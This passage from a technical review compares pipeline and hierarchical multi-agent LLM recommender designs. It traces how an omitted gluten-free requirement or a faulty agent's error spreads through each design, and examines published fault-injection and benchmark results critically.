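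Finally, the designers know where to put a check. *iAgent* places one straight after the reordering step, because an LLM that writes out a list can invent content and the original list is still available for comparison. In the birthday party pipeline, the agent that checks whether the cake matches the tablecloth has to wait until the system has found both. A check for gluten can run as soon as the system has found some cakes, so that it doesn't waste work ranking unsuitable ones.

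### ChainRec: choosing the next step for each user

The main objection to a fixed order is that it spends the same effort in the same way on everybody. For a newcomer with two purchases, an agent that describes long-term taste has almost nothing to read. For somebody whose interests have just changed, its description may be out of date. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainRec*, make this argument and replace the fixed sequence with a planner that chooses each step. (At Alibaba, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRS-Architecture*, propose replacing the fixed retrieve-then-rank pipeline with interacting agents too, but theirs look after the recommender over its whole life.)

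The planner chooses from a library of standard tools, each an LLM call with a fixed purpose. To build the library, Li and colleagues had a strong model solve training tasks and label its reasoning steps. They grouped similar steps and turned the groups into tools. Some tools describe the user's long-term taste, recent interests, likes or dislikes. Others summarise the candidates' themes or basic facts. One tool covers favourite authors, another covers the distance to a restaurant, and CandidateRank writes the final ranking. The tools return their findings in a common format of named values with a confidence between 0 and 1.

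At step $t$ the planner has

$$S_t = (u, I_{\text{cand}}, M_t),$$

where $u$ is the user, $I_{\text{cand}}$ is the candidate set and $M_t$ is the memory of tools called so far and their summarised results. The planner picks a tool, the system adds the result to the memory, and the planner picks again. Simple rules prevent it from repeating a tool, ranking before it has any evidence, or exceeding a limit on steps. The run ends when it picks CandidateRank.

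The planner is a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate successful sequences of calls. They then trained it on pairs of sequences to prefer the one with the higher score,

$$R(\tau) = \text{Quality}(L) - \lambda|\tau|,$$

where $L$ is the final list, $|\tau|$ is the number of calls, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each call counts against the sequence.

In one example from Yelp, a review site for restaurants and other local businesses, the planner called the tools for likes, themes, distance and basic facts, and then CandidateRank. The top-ranked result was a burger bar 0.44 km away with a rating of 4.5 from 294 reviews. The planner never called the tool for dislikes, so the memory did not show what this user avoids.

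ChainRec's planner is in effect a limited manager that selects each tool by name but doesn't write the tool's instructions. It can therefore skip a useful step, but it can't give a tool confusing instructions, as MACRec's Manager might do with its agents.

Li and colleagues tested ChainRec on AgentRecBench, a public benchmark. Each test has one item the user chose and 19 the user had not interacted with, and the agent can learn about these items only by calling tools. The score is the average of the hit rates at 1, 3 and 5, as a percentage. Each cell below gives ChainRec's score, then the best score by any other agent system.

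| Test situation | Amazon | Goodreads | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary history | 72.3 / 63.0 | 56.7 / 56.3 | 28.3 / 7.6 |
| New user | 70.3 / 59.7 | 67.7 / 49.3 | 13.7 / 4.3 |
| New item | 60.0 / 48.7 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 13.7 / 4.3 |
| Three-month history | 68.7 / 65.0 | 70.3 / 68.7 | 15.7 / 10.3 |
| One-week history | 74.3 / 71.3 | 69.7 / 66.3 | 14.0 / 7.7 |

ChainRec wins all fifteen comparisons. Its lead of 18.4 points for new users on Goodreads, a site for book reviews, fits the argument that newcomers need different treatment. The Yelp results deserve suspicion, even though Li and colleagues report an improvement of 272% for ordinary histories. Shuffling twenty items at random gives hit rates of 5%, 15% and 25%, which average 15%. On Yelp, the rival agents scored far below that average, and ChainRec scored slightly below it in three of the five situations. With one week of history,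 the conventional model LightGCN scored 68.9 on Yelp against ChainRec's 14.0. Something about the Yelp data probably makes these agents perform poorly, whatever order they work in.

The experiments also leave out the most useful comparison, which would run ChainRec's own tools in a fixed order. ChainRec differs from the systems it was compared with in its tools and training as well as its routing, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from choosing the steps. Li and colleagues did replace their trained planner with DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher in nine of the fifteen comparisons, taking 6.28 steps on average instead of 5.05. Good tools may therefore matter more than a specially trained planner. The planner can't repeat a tool and has only about eight to choose from, so five steps already cover most of them. A pipeline that ran them all would make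 a few more calls per user.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed order suits users about whom much is known. When Li and colleagues ran the tools on another model, Qwen2.5-72B, ChainRec won twelve comparisons, tied one and lost two. The narrow losses were on ordinary histories on Amazon (67.3 against 69.0) and three-month histories on Goodreads (62.3 against 63.0). They remark that long prompts or fixed call orders already do well where the user's behaviour is stable and informative.

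### A hierarchy as one stage of a pipeline

The hierarchy in *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* is in the middle of a longer pipeline. An earlier stage compresses the shopper's history, the hierarchy turns the compressed history into item tags, conventional recommenders find products that match the tags, and a last stage writes the explanations.

The compression stage replaces each product title or search query with a single vector. The twelve-token Chinese title of a pair of cotton slippers becomes one vector, and an example history shrinks from 21,349 tokens to 5,158. Dates and facts about the user stay in ordinary language. The RecGPT team trained the component that produces these vectors so that the LLM would answer a compressed prompt as it had answered the full one. They also trained it with questions about individual products, such as their material or season.

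The planner at the top of the hierarchy is downstream in the pipeline, and it depends on a handoff that people can't read. Somebody who opened its prompt would see that the shopper bought something three years ago, but would need the original log to learn that it was a pair of boots.

RecGPT describes a one-way flow. The planner can divide the work differently for each shopper, but the stages before and after it stay in place. ChainRec, by contrast, can change the order of its steps but has very little freedom within each one. For systems like these, it makes sense to ask the questions below about each part separately.

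| | Hierarchy | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the order? | The manager, for each request | The designers, in advance |
| Who sees the original request? | The manager; workers see it only if the manager or a shared memory supplies it | The first agent; later agents see it only if a handoff or a shared memory supplies it |
| Where do outputs meet? | At the manager or an arbiter | At the next agent in line, and finally at the ranker |
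| How many paths lead to the final list? | Usually one through each worker, all joining at the manager or arbiter | One if the order is strict; more if some agents work in parallel, as in ARAG |

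## How does an error travel through each design?

A parent has told the shopping assistant that the Mickey Mouse party must be gluten free, and the assistant recommends a chocolate cake made with wheat. One agent's mistake can cause this in either a pipeline or a hierarchy.

### A requirement lost in the pipeline

The profiler reads the whole conversation and writes: "Mickey Mouse party for a six-year-old. Red and yellow. Chocolate cake for fifteen, balloons, party favours." This profile is accurate but omits the dietary requirement. The search agent retrieves forty chocolate Mickey Mouse cakes, two of them gluten free. The checking agent compares the cakes with the profile, finds no dietary requirement there, and drops the six smallest, including both gluten-free ones. The ranker puts the best-reviewed cake first. The last agent correctly explains that the cake matches the party's colours.

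Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that a system that summarises too aggressively can drop a binding constraint, such as the gluten restriction in their example. Limits on prompt length make this more likely, and *LettinGo* (2025), a study of LLM-written user profiles, attributes the omission of critical information to them. The recommender in *SAGER* (2026) reduces part of its information about a user to about 30 tokens, which cover two or three things the person likes and a phrase describing their taste. That format has no place for things the person must avoid. The omission does little harm in SAGER, because the ranker also receives the current request and the stored preferences, and uses the short profile only to break ties. A pipeline that passed on only those 30 tokens would probably lose the dietary restriction every time.

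*ProEx* (2025) reports that an LLM's first profile of a user may also include incorrect or even meaningless statements. It analyses that profile further, then writes several new ones in deliberately different wording. This makes the recommender less dependent on one phrasing, but a mistake in the first profile could survive in all the new versions because the later steps draw on it.

Later agents often fail to notice the error. Liu and colleagues observe that an agent may rely on the previous agent's judgment of an item without rechecking the item itself. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with an invented factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The next agent buys materials for 105,000 units, another reschedules the factory, and a fourth books the trucks. A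 person might have questioned a tenfold jump in demand. The party profile contains no such odd figure, so even a careful reader could miss the omission unless they could compare the profile with the conversation.

The ranker also can't bring back the two gluten-free cakes that the checking agent cut, even if somebody tells it about the diet. Choosing among several finished lists has a similar limit. Liu and colleagues point out that if every list ranks the right item too low, even the best list contains the error. A wrong position is easier to repair than a missing item. In their test with planted errors, Liu and colleagues remove the right item from one agent's top ten but leave it in the candidate set, where a later agent can find it.

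Even a good summary can become outdated. If the parent mentions the diet just after the profiler has finished, the later stages will work from the old request. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo describe the underlying problem: sending every change to every agent can clog the system, while saving changes up leaves agents acting on old information. Stock levels and prices go stale in the same way.

### A requirement lost in the hierarchy

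In the hierarchy, the manager reads "Gluten free" but asks the cake worker only for a chocolate Mickey Mouse cake, and the worker returns one made with wheat. The manager could still catch the mistake by checking the cake against the conversation, but it compares it only with the assignment and adds it to the bundle.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) documents distortions of this kind in web search, not recommendation. Manager agents had to answer simple questions, such as when five books came out, by delegating each one to a worker agent with a search tool. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 asked its worker for the release year of a song with the same title. The worker returned the song's correct year, 2015, which was wrong for the book.

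The managers often added such details to their requests, which sometimes helped. When GPT-5 specified what type of work a title was, it was right 76% to 93% of the time for books published before its training data ended, but only 4% to 6% of the time for newer books. Shops constantly add new products, so a recommender's manager may often have to write assignments about products that weren't in its model's training data.

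*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark for agents in office workflows, found that some managers did not delegate, gave too little information, or delegated in the wrong order. An office agent with too little information tends to ask for clarification or stall, which draws attention to the problem. The cake worker has no reason to do either, because a request for chocolate Mickey Mouse cakes looks complete.

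In another version of the party example, the manager tells the worker about the gluten-free diet, but the worker finds a cake marked "wheat free" and reports it as gluten free, overlooking the barley malt in the icing. The manager receives only a name, a price and the words "gluten free: yes", so it can't detect the mistake without the ingredient list.

Stojanovska and colleagues observed a similar exchange about *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel. GPT-5, as manager, told its worker to look for a film. The worker's search results pointed to the correct book three times, but the worker guessed 1913, and the manager adopted that answer. Managers saw only the workers' final answers, so they could also miss failed searches. When a website blocked a page, a single agent still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for the teams. The affected questions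 may have differed between the set-ups, so hidden failures may not explain the whole gap. Telling workers to report their failures helped only a little.

*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests LLMs as managers, gives credit for comparing workers' outputs instead of trusting one blindly. Comparing outputs doesn't help with the cake, because only one worker looked for cakes. SwarmBench also treats vague roles and overlapping responsibilities as faults in delegation. If the manager tells two workers to handle "things for the table", the parent may get two sets of plates and no candles.

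If the manager divides the task wrongly, it can mislead every worker at once because, as Reid and colleagues note, workers generally can't see the full task. For example, if the manager mistakenly plans a Minnie Mouse party, all three workers find Minnie Mouse products, and a checker that only compares the cake with the tablecloth misses the error because the two match.

The manager can also reject good work. In Stojanovska and colleagues' study, one manager dismissed a worker's correct publication date with the words "Subagent is wrong," though managers challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. In a recommender, a good result can also disappear at this point without any disagreement, as when de Castro and colleagues' system retrieved the right product but didn't show it.

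### When the mistake enters memory

An agent may store a false fact, or a true one that later becomes outdated, and the system then applies it to every relevant request until somebody corrects it. The error can therefore affect many parties, unlike a bad cake recommendation, which affects only one. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo call such persistent errors memory drift.

In this version of the party, the stored record of the gluten restriction has a timestamp, a count of how often the record has changed, and a label showing whether the restriction belongs to a particular event or is a lasting fact about the user. Here the restriction belongs to the event, because two guests need the diet. If an agent labels it as lasting, next year's search may return only gluten-free cakes, even though those guests aren't coming.

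The parent may then buy one of those cakes because the assistant offers no others. The system could treat the purchase as confirmation and raise the count. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo propose using this count to judge whether a preference should influence the ranking, which seems risky unless the system discounts purchases that its own recommendations encouraged. They also propose giving older preferences less weight over time and putting dietary restrictions ahead of ordinary tastes. Both rules are sensible, but if the system mislabels the preference as a dietary restriction, the second rule would keep limiting the parent's options to what suited last year's guests.

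*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) examined 25 recommendation errors by the best-performing memory agent in its benchmark. Sixteen came from outdated memories that the agent had failed to discard, and seven from retrieving only some of the relevant preferences. In one case, the agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. The sample is small, and because it contains only errors, it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

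Deleting old memories freely is risky, and so is keeping all of them. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, warns that acting on them can produce harmful recommendations, and that a mistaken update can override a preference the user still holds. According to *Seeing and Reflecting* (2026), a study of memory in recommender agents, adding whole histories or past episodes to a prompt can amplify accidental preferences and cause drift.

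Sharing memory between agents involves a similar trade-off. With a blackboard like ARAG's, the cake search would have had access to "gluten free" even though the profiler left it out. But every agent would also have access to a false claim that the cake contains no gluten. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo note that agents typically treat a confident invention in shared memory as fact. Separate memories limit that spread but make errors harder to correct. In JD.com's assistant, where each agent has its own memory, correcting the manager's record could leave a worker's copy unchanged.

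The table lists these failures with the information or action that could still repair them.

| Design | Failure | What could still repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A summary omits or distorts a requirement | A later agent with access to the conversation |
| Pipeline | A stage drops a suitable item before ranking | A new search, or the earlier candidate set |
| Pipeline | A stage works from outdated information | A rerun from the stage that first used it |
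| Hierarchy | The manager divides the task wrongly | A comparison of the plan with the request |
| Hierarchy | An assignment loses or changes a requirement | A comparison of the result with the conversation |
| Hierarchy | All workers repeat the manager's mistake | A reviewer who has the request |
| Hierarchy | The manager accepts a bad result or rejects a good one | The worker's evidence, such as an ingredient list |
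| Both | A false or outdated fact stays in memory | Correction of every stored copy |

### The chance of an error somewhere

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo offer a formula for the combined risk. If agent $i$'s message is still invalid with probability $p_i$ after all checks, then for $k$ agents

$$P(\text{at least one invalid message}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

Take a pipeline with a profiler, a search agent, an agent that adds product details, and a ranker. Compare it with a hierarchy of one manager and three workers. If each agent errs 5% of the time and nobody checks anything, the result for either team is

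$$1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%.$$

Now add a check that catches 60% of the errors made by three of the agents. In the pipeline, these are the first three; in the hierarchy, they are the workers. Their error rate falls from 5% to 2%, while the ranker and the manager remain at 5%. Again the result is the same for both:

$$1 - 0.98^3 \times 0.95 = 10.6\%.$$

Checking the fourth agent equally well would reduce the figure to 7.8%. In this model, the figure depends on the checks rather than the shape of the team.

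Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a similar formula to argue for a central coordinator. If $n$ agents each err with probability $p$, and the coordinator catches a share $d$ of their errors, the chance of failure is $1-(1-p(1-d))^n$. For three programming agents with $p = 0.1$ and $d = 0.5$, that gives 14.3%, compared with 27.1% without review. The improvement comes entirely from the review, since it disappears when $d$ is zero. The formula leaves out the coordinator's own errors.

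*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable pattern in debates, where several agents discuss the same question over several rounds. Adding a hierarchy didn't reduce the overall failure rate, but letting the agents retrieve evidence cut it from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. The systems studied weren't recommenders, so the result supports the argument only by analogy.

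Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo present the formula as the chance that the user receives at least one invalid output. It actually gives the chance that any agent produces an invalid message, even one that a later agent repairs, so it can greatly overstate the risk to the user. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones.

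The formula can also understate the risk. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo call a message valid if it is factually correct, so the profile without the diet counts as valid. Applying the formula to lost requirements means counting a harmful omission as an error.

The formula also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but a search agent given a bad profile is much more likely to return bad results. The chance of a run with no errors is still $0.95^4$ if 5% is each agent's error rate when everything before it has gone right. Errors that cause other errors don't change that chance, but they do affect how much damage is done. A profiler's mistake can spoil every later stage, while a ranker's mistake affects only the order of the list. In the hierarchy, a mistake by the party-favours worker doesn't affect the cake, but a mistake by the manager can spoil the whole bundle.

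### Where the equality breaks down

The calculation counts the manager once, although it makes two kinds of decision. It divides the task at the start and chooses the results at the end. If each decision goes wrong 5% of the time and nobody checks either, the hierarchy's risk rises to

$$1 - 0.98^3 \times 0.95^2 = 15.1\%.$$

The pipeline stays at 10.6% because its designers divided the task in advance. If they divided it badly, every user gets the same bad division. Checking the manager's two decisions as well as the workers' would reduce the hierarchy's figure to 9.6%. The manager can hardly provide that check alone, since it may judge the cake by the faulty assignment it wrote.

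Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model can fail together on the same input, and that even different models often have overlapping training data. Suppose the manager asks three workers whether the cake is gluten free and accepts the majority answer. If each worker errs 5% of the time independently, the majority is wrong in only 0.7% of cases. If they always err together, because all three mistakenly treat "wheat free" as "gluten free", the majority is wrong 5% of the time. The manager also has less reason to doubt the wrong answer, because all three reports match.

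When agents' errors coincide, the main formula gives a lower chance of error. If all four agents in the earlier example failed on the same requests, the chance of any error would fall from 18.5% to 5%. But a reviewer built on the same model might miss those errors too, so the remaining 5% would be harder to remove. Pitre and colleagues found that teams using a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more failures to recover from mistakes. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports that when most agents begin with the same wrong answer, debate tends to amplify the error. Shared errors can go uncaught in pipelines when the checker uses the same model as the agents it checks, and in hierarchies when the manager treats agreement among workers as evidence that they are right.

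Some information is simply gone. Banu applies a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, to messages between agents. Let $R$ be the parent's dietary requirement, $C$ the conversation and $S$ the profiler's summary of it. Then

$$I(R;S) \le I(R;C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising the conversation can preserve what it reveals about the diet or lose some of it, but can't add to it. An agent that receives only the summary might guess that a guest avoids gluten, but it can't recover the parent's answer.

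A check on the profile therefore has to use the original conversation. If the checker in the earlier pipeline reads only the profile, and the profiler's errors are all omissions, it catches none of them. The profiler's error rate stays at 5%, like the ranker's, and the pipeline's risk becomes

$$1 - 0.98^2 \times 0.95^2 = 13.3\%.$$

That is still below the 15.1% for the hierarchy with an unchecked manager, but the error rates are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the result.

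One practical advantage of the hierarchy is that the manager normally still has the conversation when the cake worker reports back, so the designers can make it compare the cake with what the parent said. In a pipeline, the profiler finishes long before there is a cake to check, but a final checker can make the same comparison if it receives both the conversation and the ingredient list.

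## Which design has contained errors better in experiments?

The calculations above used invented error rates. Researchers measure real ones by planting a mistake in one agent's output and recording how the other agents respond. Liu and colleagues did this with several recommenders, including MACRec, and their experiment comes closest to comparing the two designs in recommendation. The other studies below used agent teams that write code, solve puzzles or do research, so their results apply to recommenders only by analogy.

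### A wrong list in a recommender

In Liu and colleagues' MADRec system, two agents rank the same 30 candidates. An Interaction Agent works from what the user has watched or bought, and a Semantic Agent works from what the items are about. Each agent reads the other's ranking and the reasons for it, criticises both, and ranks again. After two rounds, a judge merges the two lists.

The experiment uses cases where an agent's top ten includes the right item, the one the user chose next. Before the list reaches the next agent, the researchers replace that item with one ranked between 21st and 30th. They leave everything else unchanged, including the candidate set, the scores and the written reasons, so a later agent can put the right item back.

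Suppose the researchers plant $n$ errors. In $t$ of these cases, the right item is missing from the next agent's top ten. In $c$ of those $t$ cases, it returns to the top ten of the final list. Then

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{t}{n}, \qquad \text{correction} = \frac{c}{t}, \qquad \text{persistence} = \frac{t-c}{n}.$$

| System | Where the error went in | Transfer | Correction | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
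| MACRec | Between the Reflector and the Manager | 43.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| MACF | Between one worker and the manager | 35.1% | 45.2% | 19.2% |
| One agent revising its own list | Before the first revision | 23.6% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| MADRec, one-way | Between the Interaction Agent and the Semantic Agent | 25.1% | 55.2% | 11.2% |
| MADRec, two-way | Between the Interaction Agent and the Semantic Agent | 14.7% | 87.9% | 1.8% |

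At these rates, of every 1,000 errors planted in MACRec, 436 get past the next stage. Later steps repair 136 of those, and the other 300 reach the final list. MACF is another hierarchy, in which the workers represent similar users and related items, and a manager runs their discussion. In the one-way version of MADRec, the Semantic Agent reads the Interaction Agent's list but does not reply.

The two systems with managers did worst, and the one-way version, the closest to a pipeline here, did much better. This comparison doesn't show that pipelines contain errors better, because the errors entered at different points. In MACRec, the error comes from the Reflector after the first attempt, when little of the process remains to correct it. MADRec makes five model calls (two agents over two rounds, plus a judge), and four of them come after the planted error.

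The one-way version also keeps MADRec's evidence checker and judge, which a plain pipeline lacks. Its Interaction Agent revises its own earlier list, which the researchers did not damage, and the judge merges the revised list into the result. In the birthday party pipeline, the profiler runs only once. A plain pipeline would so probably repair fewer than 55.2% of the errors that reached its next stage.

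A fairer comparison is between the two versions of MADRec, which use the same agents, checker, judge and number of model calls. They differ in whether the Interaction Agent receives feedback from the Semantic Agent. With that feedback, persistence fell from 11.2% to 1.8%. However, the transfer rates also differed, at 25.1% without feedback and 14.7% with it. They ought to be about equal, because in both versions the Semantic Agent's first task is to read the same kind of damaged list. Different instructions or test cases might explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues don't discuss it. If the two-way version had started from a transfer rate of 25.1% and still corrected 87.9% of those errors, about 3.0% would have persisted, so the feedback would still look valuable.

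A single agent that revised its own list, using as many model calls as MADRec, let 11.5% of errors persist. This is a useful baseline for judging the value of a team. Adding a second agent that could read but not reply made almost no difference.

The rates are a limited guide to real mistakes for two reasons. First, the table omits runs without a planted error, and an agent will sometimes drop the right item from its top ten in those runs too, so some of the "transfer" may be ordinary disagreement about taste. Second, the planted error is unusually easy to spot. The substitute item comes from the bottom third of the candidates, and the original scores and reasons contradict its new place, whereas a natural mistake usually comes with reasons that support it.

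MADRec has also repaired a natural mistake in at least one published case. The Interaction Agent left Hitchcock's *Vertigo* out of its first top ten because it had little viewing data. The Semantic Agent identified the film as a match for the user's taste for psychological suspense, the Interaction Agent then moved it up, and it finished third. *Vertigo* was among the 30 candidates throughout. Nobody in this experiment removed an item from the candidate set or a requirement from a profile, the failures that would hurt the parent planning a gluten-free party.

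### Faulty agents in other kinds of team

The best-known evidence for hierarchies comes from general agent teams. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent in each team faulty and measured how far the team's score fell. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes. In others they altered its messages after it wrote them, changing a fifth of the lines by default. The teams wrote programs, solved trick arithmetic questions, translated sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. They ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both far behind current models.

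Scores fell by 5.51 points on average for the teams that Huang and colleagues class as hierarchical, 10.54 points for teams whose agents all talk to one another, and 23.72 points for linear teams. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, but still ranks them as the most resilient.)

The linear teams are pipelines in the sense used here. One is MetaGPT, whose five agents follow the procedures of a software company, and the other passes work from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In one "hierarchical" team, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them. The other, AgentVerse, recruits agents that work on a solution together over several rounds. Neither resembles a team whose manager gives each worker a different item to find, such as cakes or balloons. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' small drop to the agent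 at the top, which sees several versions of the answer to one sub-task.

The faulty agent's role may also have favored the debate over the linear teams. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the coder, whose program every other agent depended on, while in the debate it was one of two debaters and never the judge. A smaller test suggests that the role matters, since MetaGPT scored 26.8 on programming with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who decides what the engineer should build.

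The mix of tasks also favours the hierarchies. One of the two linear teams only wrote programs, and faulty agents lowered scores by far the most in programming, by 22.56 points compared with 4.70 in translation. The task mix can't fully explain the hierarchies' advantage, though, because one of the fully connected teams also only wrote programs. Inserted errors sometimes improved results. When the researchers added an obvious bug, another agent might ask for a correction, and the coder would fix an older bug along with the new one. Inserted errors also raised the debating team's score on judging chatbot answers by up to 12.1%, and such gains reduce the average loss for hierarchies.

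The most useful result for anyone building a pipeline comes from the repairs Huang and colleagues made to the three-agent coding pipeline without changing the order of the agents. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected every message.

| Coding pipeline | Score without checks | Score with both checks |
|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 76.8 |
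| Coder with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 75.0 |
| Coder with altered messages | 40.9 | 73.8 |

The checks recovered 96.4% of the loss when the coder had bad instructions and about 93% when the researchers altered the coder's messages. A pipeline that includes checks for mistakes can therefore be nearly as robust as the hierarchies in this study.

A bug is easier for an inspector to find than the diet missing from the party profile, because the bug is present in the code. But even visible errors can slip through if they are labelled as correct. In one example, a team spotted a bug but accepted the same faulty line after someone added a comment saying the bug had been fixed. A worker's note that a cake is "gluten free: yes" could have the same effect on a manager.

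### When the manager spreads the error

A falling score shows that an error did damage, but not which agents picked it up. To track this, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted the agents that stated it or relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

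By the end of the run, the error had reached every agent in MetaGPT and in both hierarchies, which were built with LangGraph and CrewAI. In a pipeline built with LangChain, a toolkit for LLM applications, it had reached an average of 89.2% of agents. Each of these four teams had four agents. Some of the six teams in the study included a reviewer, but a reviewer alone did not reliably stop the spread.

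The error spread more slowly in a pipeline, where it moved one agent at a time, than in a hierarchy, where it reached most of the team as soon as the manager had adopted it, which took two messages in LangGraph. The pipeline's slower spread leaves more places to stop the error, and the LangChain average implies that in some runs it stopped spreading partway. In both designs, later corrections came after more work had been contaminated. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a workflow, the error had contaminated 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 3.9 by the sixth step.

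They also describe the spread with a formula borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the false claim at round $t$, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s messages and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j \bigl(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that an agent picks up the claim from a message it reads, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops a claim it held. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that pick it up from at least one of the agents they read.

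Xie and colleagues derive from this a warning rule that a small error will grow if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. The spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, measures how strongly messages feed back around the network. It is 2 in a hierarchy of one manager and four workers that all report back. They fitted the formula to a test in which five agents passed on a meaningless codeword, and got $\beta = 0.67$ and $\delta = 0$ for the hierarchy, so the rule correctly predicts growth.

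The rule fails for pipelines. Nothing feeds back in a strict pipeline, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the rule predicts no growth whatever the value of $\beta$. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the five-agent pipeline, compared with all of them in the hierarchy. An error in a pipeline needs no feedback to reach the end, only a series of successful handoffs. (The agents also had no reason to doubt a codeword, so the test measures how easily text travels and not how well agents reject mistakes.)

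In a hierarchy, how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the manager, it reached 100% of the team. When they planted it in a worker, the figure was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. These worker figures may be too low to be explained by the manager catching the mistake. If these rates are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, one infected agent out of four would already be 25%, so the error often failed to take hold even in the worker where the researchers planted it. In LangGraph, the manager chooses which worker to run, and it may sometimes never have called that one.

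How many agents an error reaches is also a poor guide to how much harm it does in a recommender. If the cake worker returns a cake made with wheat, the error may reach only that worker and the manager's bundle, never the decorations worker, and still spoil the party for the two guests.

### What the 17.2 and 4.4 figures measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is often quoted for its finding that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents under a central manager only 4.4 times. These factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers, so they don't settle the question in favor of hierarchies. Kim and colleagues estimate them from the text in the run logs. The revised version of the paper, which covers 260 combinations of model, design and task, keeps both numbers but now labels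 them "trace-level" factors.

For wrong answers, the paper reports that a team's failure rate is roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The average success rates it reports imply even smaller differences. The third column below is calculated from the second.

| Design | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
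| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central manager | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Manager plus direct talk between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed more often, but far less than 17 times as often. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of each design, such as its efficiency, the trace-level factor was not significantly related to success ($p = 0.658$).

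The study also didn't include a pipeline to compare with the hierarchy. Its "independent" agents work in parallel without seeing one another's results, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.

Kim and colleagues' count of omission errors is more relevant to the lost diet. In these errors, an agent fails to use something that the team had already established. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for teams with a central manager. This is good evidence that a manager can retain details while combining the agents' work. There is no figure for pipelines, however, so the results don't allow a direct comparison of the two designs.

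The results also varied widely by task, which averages over six kinds of task don't show. On financial research, a central manager raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One worker read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the manager combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a central manager lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its fixed budget on messages. Planning a party looks more like the financial research. Ranking ten films for one viewer may be harder to divide among agents, though the study didn't test it.

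### The same question or different parts?

In these experiments, hierarchies lost little performance when one debater was faulty, spread a manager's error to all the other agents, and on average failed about as often as a single agent. These findings might be consistent if a manager contains errors when it compares several answers to the same question, but not when each worker does a different part of the job.

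There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, compares agent teams with electronic circuits made of unreliable components. Engineers can get a reliable result from such a circuit by feeding several copies of a signal into one component that outputs the majority value. Workers who do different parts of a task supply no copies, so the manager has nothing to compare a wrong part with. At the 5% error rate used earlier, a majority of three independent workers doing the same task was wrong in 0.7% of cases. If the three handle cakes, decorations and favours instead, at least one part is wrong 14.3% of the time.

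The debate in Huang and colleagues' study fits this account, and MACF may too. MACF's manager receives input from several agents about the same candidates, whereas MACRec's analysts report on different things, and fewer planted errors survived in MACF. But the two systems differ in so many other ways that this comparison is weak support.

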